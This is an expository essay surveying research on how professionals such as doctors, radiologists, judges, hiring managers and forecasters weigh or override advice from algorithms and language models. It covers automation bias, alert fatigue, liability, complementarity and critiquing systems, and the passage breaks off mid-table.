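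The two models disagreed on 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. The detailed table of these effects appears to have the signs reversed for one of the models, but correcting them still leaves no clear pattern.

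The experiment rules out effects much larger than one percentage point, so officers didn't follow the scores mechanically. The scores could still have had an effect that matters to applicants, because only 4% get in and one more percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

Officers also had little reason to follow the score. The models predicted what the same admissions office would have done in earlier years, using facts already in the application, so the overlap was nearly complete. Officers had side information from the recommendation letters, which the models could not use. Their behaviour is consistent with using advice well, but also with never looking at it. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have ignored the score, or may have given it weight while treating small differences as noise.

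Experts do respond to scores in other settings. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores. The judges systematically departed from the scores by being lenient to young defendants, and they relied on the scores less over time.

Ideally, an expert would give a machine's advice little weight when she has important information that the machine lacks, and more weight otherwise. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues which found that people with private information weigh AI advice naively. In their account, people tend to give the advice about the same weight whether or not their private information matters, so they follow it too closely when the machine has missed something and too little when it hasn't.

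### Drug alerts and pharmacists

Hospital doctors respond very differently to advice about prescriptions from machines and from people. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn her that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. By contrast, *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (Leape and colleagues, 1999) reported that doctors accepted 362 of a pharmacist's 366 recommendations about drug orders.

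Selection could explain much of this gap, since pharmacists can filter out useless warnings before doctors see them. Suppose the software issues 1,000 alerts, and 100 of them call for a change to the prescription. A pharmacist looks into all 1,000 and raises 90 with the doctor, including 80 of the 100 that call for a change. A doctor who makes a change only when it is needed will accept 10% of the software's alerts and 89% of the pharmacist's recommendations, even if she has no preference for people over machines.

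In practice, alerts are often irrelevant, but doctors also override good ones. Nanji and colleagues examined more than 157,000 alerts to doctors treating outpatients in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Doctors overrode about 53% of the alerts, and reviewers who checked a sample of these overrides judged about 53% appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts. Reviewers agreed with 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts, but with only 12% of the overrides of alerts about patients whose kidneys might not clear the drug.

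Receiving many poor alerts can make doctors miss the good ones. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. It may make sense to spend little time on each alert if most are useless, but doctors then override some valuable ones without considering them.

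The pharmacist in the intensive care unit also joined the doctors on their rounds and could advise them while they were still choosing a drug, whereas an alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen. A pharmacist can suggest a substitute, answer objections and explain why this patient is at risk, which helps the doctor see whether the advice rests on something she has overlooked. Some doctors may also accept a pharmacist's advice out of politeness, because a colleague is harder to dismiss than an alert.

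Doctors often don't follow advice from people either. Kwint and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies in which pharmacists checked patients' medicines and sent recommendations to their general practitioners. On average, the doctors carried out about half of the recommendations, with a range from 17% to 86%, and they carried out more when they worked closely with the pharmacists. When a pharmacist sends a list from a distance, doctors may follow it at a rate closer to that for the software. None of these studies randomly assigned the same recommendations to come from a pharmacist or a computer, so they can't show how much of the gap would remain if both gave equally relevant advice, at the same time and with the same reasons.

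### Why an expert may never learn which is better

A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert often gets no sign that she was wrong. If the alert concerns a 2% risk of serious harm, she will see no harm about 49 times out of 50 when she overrides it. A biopsy shows whether a doctor was right to suspect cancer, but if she decides against one, she may not learn for years, if ever, whether the patient had it.

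*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a decision maker who doesn't know whether a machine is better or worse than she is. She learns the truth about a case only if she acts, so she updates her belief about the machine only after those cases.

Suppose one patient in ten has cancer, and a doctor orders a biopsy whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is above 9%. She detects 80% of cancers and wrongly suspects 25% of healthy patients. A better machine would detect 90% and wrongly flag 20%, while a worse one would detect 70% and wrongly flag 30%. Her errors and the machine's are independent. She has the better machine but doesn't know it.

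While she trusts the machine, she orders biopsies for the patients it flags. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 with cancer and 180 without. Each cancer multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Because there are two false alarms for every cancer, she loses trust in the machine. It has also correctly cleared 720 healthy patients, but she doesn't count them because they had no biopsies to confirm the result.

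Once her trust is low enough, she goes by her own judgement and orders biopsies for 80 patients with cancer and 225 without. The machine advised against 188 of these biopsies, and the results show it was right about 180. She now sees many of the correct negative answers that she missed before, so her trust recovers and she starts to follow the machine again.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if cases needing action are rare enough, her belief in a better machine will rise and fall in this way forever. She never dismisses the machine for good, but she keeps overruling it. If such cases are common, she may make the opposite mistake and become certain that a worse machine is better than she is. Suppose half of the patients are ill, and she treats anyone who is more likely than not to be ill. Suppose also that the worse machine flags 350 of 500 ill patients and wrongly flags 150 of 500 healthy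 ones. If she follows it, she sees far more successes than false alarms and never finds out that it missed 150 ill patients.

The decision maker would learn the truth if she always acted on her own judgement and used the results only to check the machine. But a doctor whose machine was better than she was would then treat patients less well while she learned. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, stresses that people who regularly override a good machine may not inherently mistrust it. The same failures also occur in a version of the model where the decision maker moderately mistrusts the machine.

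The trap depends on the expert ignoring every case she can't verify. In the first example, the better machine would flag about 270 patients in 1,000 and the worse one about 340, so she could tell which she had by counting its alarms. A doctor may also later learn of cancers that she and the machine both missed. An expert who keeps good records is therefore less likely to stay stuck than the one in the model, but she has to review the machine's whole record, not only the cases she remembers acting on.

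### Accepting wrong advice

Experts can also give a machine too much weight. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

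| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seems to have given some protection, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. There were only five of these readers. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read anyway, and nobody read them without a suggestion, so the table can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

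In the randomised study *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients described in short case histories. Their accuracy was 73% without help. An ordinary AI model raised it by about three percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers also showed some clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. This could have exposed the bias, but it didn't significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

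In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician saw a language model's advice on six cases. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given sound advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given flawed advice scored 73%. The physicians evidently didn't catch all the errors despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

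Accepting wrong advice isn't always a mistake in judgement. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, a machine is right 90% of the time, and she can't tell when either is more likely to be wrong. If their errors are independent, she should follow the machine whenever they disagree. Over 1,000 cases, she would make about 80 errors that she would have avoided alone, but avoid about 180 that she would have made. The clinicians in these experiments may have assumed that the systems were usually right, but researchers had made them wrong unusually often. The experiments therefore measure how well clinicians detect errors, not how much harm a good system would do in a hospital.

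Whether an expert notices a machine's error may depend on the type of evidence she has. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline using a tool that sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. Lee and colleagues report that these workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had details from the call that could contradict the score. A radiologist who looks at the same image as the machine has no such independent check, and the machine's suggestion may change what she thinks she sees.

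### Blame for overriding a machine

An expert may also follow a machine because she expects more blame if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. Let s be her confidence in her own answer after she has taken the disagreement into account, and let B be the blame for an error after overriding the machine, divided by the blame for an error after following it. To minimise the blame she can expect, she should follow the machine whenever:

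s/(1 − s) < B

If she would get the same blame either way, B is 1, and she follows the machine only when it is more likely than she is to be right. In the earlier example, the expert is right 90% of the time and the adviser 80% of the time, and a disagreement leaves her 69% confident in her own answer. Her odds of being right are then 2.25 to 1, so she will give way if overriding carries more than 2.25 times the blame, even though she knows that giving way will make her less accurate.

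In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine that they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. When AI had also missed the bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient. When AI had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. This makes B about 1.5 for the bleed and 1.2 for the cancer. A radiologist who thought only about liability would then defer to the AI on a bleed whenever she was less than about 59% sure of her own reading. Online participants who read a short description may judge differently from real jurors, and a radiologist may fear a lawsuit more than these figures warrant.

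Agreement with a machine can also protect experts from blame for decisions they were reluctant to make. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges worried less about being blamed for releasing someone who then committed a violent crime, since they could point to the recommendation. If so, a recommendation could change a judge's decision even if it taught her nothing about the defendant.

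The most direct test of this on clinicians is a small study, *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) Results Impact Radiologists, and If So, What Can We Do about It?* (2023), in which Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists look for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, with AI results that were sometimes wrong. Wrong results led them to make errors they didn't make without AI. They made fewer of these errors when they believed the hospital would delete the AI result than when they believed it would stay in the patient's file, where a lawyer could later find it.

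## Whether decisions improve when experts choose which advice to follow

An expert who accepts good advice and rejects bad advice will do better than one who always obeys her adviser or never listens to him. But she has to be able to tell which advice is good. In 1989, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen worked out what happens if she can't, in a short paper called *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*

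In their example, a computer program gives the right answer 70% of the time, and its user is right 60% of the time when she works alone. She considers each of the program's answers and accepts half of them, but she is no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. When she rejects an answer, she has to solve the problem herself in the time she has left, and is then right only 40% of the time. Her overall accuracy is:

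0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

She does worse than the program, and worse than she would have done without it. Part of the loss comes from the time she spends considering the advice. If considering it took no time, she would be right 60% of the time after rejecting an answer, and her overall accuracy would be 65%. That is better than working alone but still worse than accepting every answer, because she rejects good advice as readily as bad.

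Suppose she has some ability to choose and accepts 70% of the program's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 problems, she accepts 490 right answers and 90 wrong ones. She rejects the other 420 and solves 168 of those problems herself, so she is right 658 times, or about 66%. She does better than she would alone, but she would have been right 700 times if she had accepted every answer. With the other figures unchanged, she would have to accept about 78% of the right answers and reject about 78% of the wrong ones to match the program. If she manages only 59% of each, she does about as well as she would alone. Anywhere between these two figures, the program helps her, but she would be right more often if she stopped overriding it.

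Her accuracy falls further if she and the program find the same problems easy. The calculation above assumes that she has a 40% chance of solving a problem after rejecting an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Suppose instead that she can still solve 40% of all problems in the time available, but only ones the program also gets right. She then solves 120 of the 210 problems on which she rejected a right answer and none of the 210 on which she rejected a wrong one, so her accuracy drops from 66% to 61%. For this reason, Lehner and colleagues doubted the popular idea that programs should imitate the way human experts solve problems.

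In one of their more hopeful examples, a program is right only 55% of the time, less often than its user, but it can raise her accuracy to 68% if she accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones.

She can also gain without judging the advice, if she can tell when she is likely to fail. Suppose she predicts whether she will solve each problem and is right 70% of the time. She works alone when she expects to succeed and accepts the program's answer when she doesn't. Of the 600 problems in 1,000 that she could solve, she solves 420 herself. She leaves 460 of the 1,000 to the program, which gets 322 right. Together they are right 742 times, more often than the program alone. This assumes that their errors are independent and that deciding whether to use the program takes her no time. If she could always tell which of them was right, they would be right 880 times.

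Lehner and colleagues thought most users would choose poorly, because few programs helped them see when the advice was likely to be wrong. But their figures are invented, and their result depends on how well people choose, which researchers have since measured in several professions. The evidence sometimes also shows whether experts who override advice had side information or were mistaken.

### Giving advice the same weight every time

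In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested the habit, mentioned earlier, of giving an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not people have information the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a shop manager always averages her own sales forecast with an algorithm's. One week the algorithm predicts 100 sales, and she predicts 140 because she knows about a promotion that isn't in its data. She settles on 120, and the shop sells 140. The next week she has no special information. The algorithm again predicts 100, she predicts 80 and settles on 90, and the shop sells 100. She would have been right both times if she had ignored the algorithm in the first week and followed it completely in the second, so no fixed weight would have worked for both.

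In an online experiment, participants predicted the demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling people which facts the algorithm takes into account, without necessarily explaining how it uses them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, because participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging, so that they adjusted the algorithm's figure only to allow for their own side information. This reduced error by 34%. With this approach, the shop manager would add 40 to the first week's forecast of 100 for the promotion and leave the second week's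 forecast at 100.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking them how far an algorithm should adjust its forecast to allow for information it doesn't use. It proves mathematically that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions, because people's answers contain random error.

An expert therefore benefits from knowing what her adviser has missed as well as what he has found out. This may be harder to know in a real company than in an experiment. A manager who has followed a product for years may not be able to tell how much of her forecast comes from facts the algorithm lacks and how much from the sales figures they have both seen.

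### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies that make or distribute goods often have a computer produce sales forecasts, which their planners then adjust. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies with actual sales. In three of the four, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

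Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. One would expect this if planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as a customer's plan to place a big order, and small changes when a number just looks wrong to them. Planners may also feel they ought to change something, since adjusting forecasts is their job.

Upward adjustments were also much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. The planners' overrides therefore reflected both useful side information and a bias. A company could keep most of the benefit by discouraging small changes and asking for a reason for every large upward one.

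Companies care about profit as well as accuracy, since running out of an expensive part costs more than running out of a cheap one. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American chain that sells car parts. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92%. The gains were largest for products with high margins, short sales histories or large suppliers. The result for short histories suggests that people contributed information the algorithm lacked, because it has the least data on those products.

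In an earlier field experiment, also at a car parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that profits fell overall when merchants could override the tool's final decisions about stock. The two experiments differ in other ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that correcting an input leaves the rest of the calculation to the algorithm, while overriding the final decision replaces all of it, including the parts that the algorithm does better.

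### Managers who overrule hiring tests

A manager who interviews a job applicant learns things that a written test can't measure, so she may have good reason to hire someone with a lower score. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined whether managers use this freedom well. They studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs and had introduced a test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. After a company introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 15% longer.

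Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Hoffman and colleagues counted these exceptions and found that managers who made more of them hired people who left sooner. Managers with useful information beyond the scores should have had the opposite result, because they would have made exceptions only for applicants who were better than their scores suggested.

This comparison could be unfair to a manager who made many exceptions because her green applicants happened to be weak. But managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired that person later, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare these applicants with the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The green applicants tended to stay in the job longer.

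Managers may have cared about something other than how long staff stay, such as how fast they work. Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on output, they found no sign that exceptions raised it. Their results are averages, so some individual exceptions were probably good. The results may also not apply to senior jobs, where an interviewer can learn much more that a test leaves out.

Part of the problem may be that managers don't know how well they choose. The special-issue introduction also describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), in which 754 managers could hire people themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm. When managers received feedback on how well they had chosen, the share who left the choice to the algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. They had learned nothing new about the algorithm, so their confidence in themselves had presumably changed.

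### Judges who override risk scores

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may also know things that a risk score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether judges use this information well by studying bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Judges there saw a report that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The report also recommended release or detention, and judges frequently decided against the recommendation.

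A judge may override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, so overriding it doesn't mean she is worse at predicting. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of them fail, meaning they miss a court date or face a new arrest. If only 140 would have failed had the court released the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores, the judge's choices caused 20 more failures than the algorithm's would have, with the same number of people released.

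The researchers could not observe whether jailed defendants would have missed a court date if released. But cases in this city went to judges more or less at random, so more lenient judges released some similar defendants. The researchers used the results of those releases to estimate what would have happened under the algorithm.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. These judges resemble the first user in Lehner and colleagues' analysis, who couldn't tell good advice from bad.

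The good judges were similar to the others in age, other demographic characteristics, political affiliation and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that limited overrides would therefore restrict the good judges as much as the others.

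Angelova and colleagues then looked for signs that the good judges had information the risk tool lacked. They built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts the tool used. The good judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so they must have been adding useful information beyond those facts. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, so whatever they added made their decisions less accurate.

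The weaker judges' mistakes included giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the report, which are much better predictors. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey about setting bail, they attached more importance than the good judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and how much money a defendant had.

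The comparison would be unfair if judges were pursuing other legitimate aims. In this city the law lets them consider only the risk of a missed court date or new crime, and the results were similar for each of these outcomes and for defendants of different races and ages. But some judges may still have had other reasons for their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or reoffended changed little. The judges had the same information about defendants throughout, so at least some of their earlier overrides depended on what voters might think.

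Evidence on doctors who depart from medical guidelines is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about medication, perhaps because they know more.

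### Radiologists with an AI system

Judges and hiring managers work on cases where the right answer may never be known. In radiology, researchers can give the same image to many experts, with and without advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients.

The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's estimate of the chance that the patient had each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI system had seen. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so a panel of five experienced chest specialists supplied the correct answers.

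The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them on average, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, reducing the distance from the correct answer by 4%. The radiologists and the AI system therefore both had useful side information, but the radiologists failed to combine the two.

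The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. Their accuracy also rose when they had been unsure themselves, and fell when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. By Good's theorem, these losses mean they weren't using the advice correctly.

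Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations against these results. In the one that fitted best, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI system's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own evidence nearly full weight. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

Underweighting alone can't explain the losses, because an expert who moves too little in the right direction still becomes more accurate. Ignoring the overlap between the advice and what she already knows is worse because it can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a certain condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow on one of them puts the chance at 60%. When she gives 60%, the AI system usually gives about 70%, but this time it gives 30%. That is surprisingly low and should reassure her. If she treats it as independent evidence,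 she will compare it with 10% instead and become more worried.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this kind of reversal occurred in 22.5% of cases, where seeing the AI system's estimate made radiologists less accurate. Radiologists became more accurate in the quarter of cases where treating the evidence as independent led them to move in the right direction but not too far. These results fit Amin and colleagues' model of correlation neglect, described earlier.

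Distrust of the AI system doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Before the experiment, the radiologists read about its record and studied 50 examples of its output, and afterwards only 16% said it was inaccurate. How well they judged their own ability may have mattered more. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Daniel Martin (2026), which found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the system.

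Agarwal and colleagues also worked out whether the AI system alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the system's estimate should decide each case. They took into account the cost of a missed diagnosis and about $10 for a radiologist's time. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed diagnosis is expensive enough, the best policy involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of those she doesn't see the system's estimate. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would never keep the estimate from them. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, that policy would leave 21% of cases to the system, because a radiologist who saw the estimate would reach the same decision as the system.

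This result depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. The AI system was also an academic one from 2019 that gave only a probability for each condition. A radiologist might learn more from a system that described its findings in the image. Even so, Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of this study's researchers, and Eric Topol have drawn a similar conclusion about practice, calling for radiologists and AI systems to have clearly separate roles.

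Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a slightly different answer in a related fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. People responded too little to the AI, partly because they distrusted it but mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, and so fell short of the first condition for listening, doubt about one's own ability.

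### When the pair does better than either alone

Complementarity means that the expert with advice does better than both the expert alone and the adviser alone. If a program that is right 70% of the time helps an expert improve from 60% to 66% accuracy, the expert has gained from the advice, but the pair hasn't achieved complementarity because the program alone is more accurate.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, showed gains.

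The human-AI pair tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, expertise helps in a way that comparing accuracy alone would miss. But the experiments included many lay participants and simple classification programs, and most took place before language models became common, so they are a poor guide to what an experienced doctor can do with a recent model.

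In some workplaces, people and algorithms show complementarity, meaning they do better together than either does alone. The special-issue introduction describes *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment on loan applications. Human evaluators and an algorithm assessed applications together in four versions of the task, which differed in how much information they had and whether the algorithm gave its reasons. Complementarity occurred in all four.

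The gains came from cases where evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, since an evaluator who always agreed with it would add nothing. The gains were larger when evaluators overrode the algorithm because they had noticed inconsistencies in its output. These evaluators had found a sign that a particular recommendation was wrong, rather than simply preferring their own opinion. Lehner and colleagues thought most users would be unable to find such signs.

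### Doctors using language models

A doctor can question a language model and ask for its reasons, which she can't do with the programs in most of these studies. In principle, this should help her choose which advice to follow, but an early trial was discouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources, and the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

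The doctors had the same written cases as the model, so they had no extra information about the patients. Some may have noticed mistakes in the model's answers, but on balance the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers. Many also had little experience with such models and may not have asked it for a full diagnosis.

Later trials have been more favourable. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients in five written cases, which meant choosing tests and treatments as well as making a diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so there was no sign that their judgement improved on its advice.

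In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) tried a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a language model assessed the case separately, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The table shows average accuracy.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their opinion before seeing the model's | 82% |
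| Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 90% |

The clinicians closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between themselves and the model. This is a large improvement on the 2024 trial, though the model and cases were different. The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant, so the trial can't show whether clinicians lost accuracy by departing from the model's advice, and it gives no evidence that they gained any.

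Trials with written cases are a hard test of an expert's judgement because they remove the extra information she would normally have. A doctor with a patient in front of her can see that he is in pain, ask another question or notice that he hasn't understood the last one. In a written case, the writer has already gathered this information and put it into words for the model. But a doctor who often accepted a model's errors in written cases, as some did in the trials of flawed advice described earlier, might do the same in a clinic.

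The largest study of clinicians at work, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool based on a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They were free to ignore the warnings. Independent doctors who reviewed records of the visits judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it.

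OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study. The reviewers judged the clinicians' notes, so some of the improvement could reflect better note-taking. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. No patients were treated by the model alone, so the study can't test whether clinicians and the model do better together than either would alone. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors than those without it, but the comparison doesn't show how often they were right to ignore a warning.

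## Ways of giving advice that experts can use

The tool in the Nairobi clinics left the diagnosis to clinicians and commented on what they had written. Designers of medical software first tried this approach in the early 1980s, when doctors made little use of programs that gave good advice.

The best known of these programs was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them who had chosen each one. The specialists rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, while the rates for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. Yet doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. A consultation could take half an hour of typing answers to questions,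 and the doctor had to finish it before she learned whether MYCIN's recommendation differed from hers. She therefore spent just as much time on cases where the advice didn't help her.

A better method would show the expert where she is likely to be wrong or tell her something she doesn't know, and otherwise take up little of her time.

### Commenting on the expert's own plan

Langlotz and Shortliffe described one such method in *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983). Their program, ONCOCIN, helped Stanford doctors treat cancer patients. It originally proposed a treatment itself, which annoyed some doctors. In the new version, the doctor entered her own plan, and the program compared it with the one it would have proposed and explained any significant differences. Most plans didn't differ significantly from the program's, so it usually didn't need to interrupt her.

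Perry Miller built a similar program at Yale, called ATTENDING, for anaesthetists. The user entered the patient's medical problems, the operation and a proposed anaesthetic, and the program wrote a few paragraphs on the risks and benefits of that plan and its alternatives. Miller argued that this suited medicine because doctors often have several reasonable ways to treat a patient, and a program that recommends only one makes the others look like mistakes.

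A critique gives the expert a reason to doubt a particular decision, and she can check that reason against what she knows, such as a newer test result. In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), Guerlain and colleagues found that laboratory technologists identifying antibodies in blood made fewer errors when a program criticised their work.

But a critique comes after the expert has made up her mind, when she may be attached to her answer. Critiques also lose their advantage if the program issues them too often. The drug alerts described earlier are critiques of doctors' prescriptions, and doctors override at least half of them.

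### Learning when to speak

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a program to decide when its advice would help. They began with data from an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In 66% of cases, the person's first prediction was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. In 36% of all cases it was more accurate, and in about a third of those the person made it worse after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

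Their system combines that algorithm with an advising policy, which determines whether to show the estimate. To train the policy, Noti and Chen took 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made about past defendants and checked whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to what actually happened. It was closer in a third of cases. They then fitted a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict when the algorithm would be closer, based on the facts of the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's prediction. Users of the system make their own prediction first and see the algorithm's estimate only if the policy predicts that it will be more accurate than theirs.

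Noti and Chen tested the system on 1,096 people recruited online, who each made predictions about 50 defendants. The score in the table is one minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions. A prediction of 30% risk scores 0.51 if the defendant then breaks the terms and 0.91 if the defendant keeps them. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When people saw the advice | Right choice to speak or stay silent | Weight of advice | Score |
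|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.32 | 0.770 |
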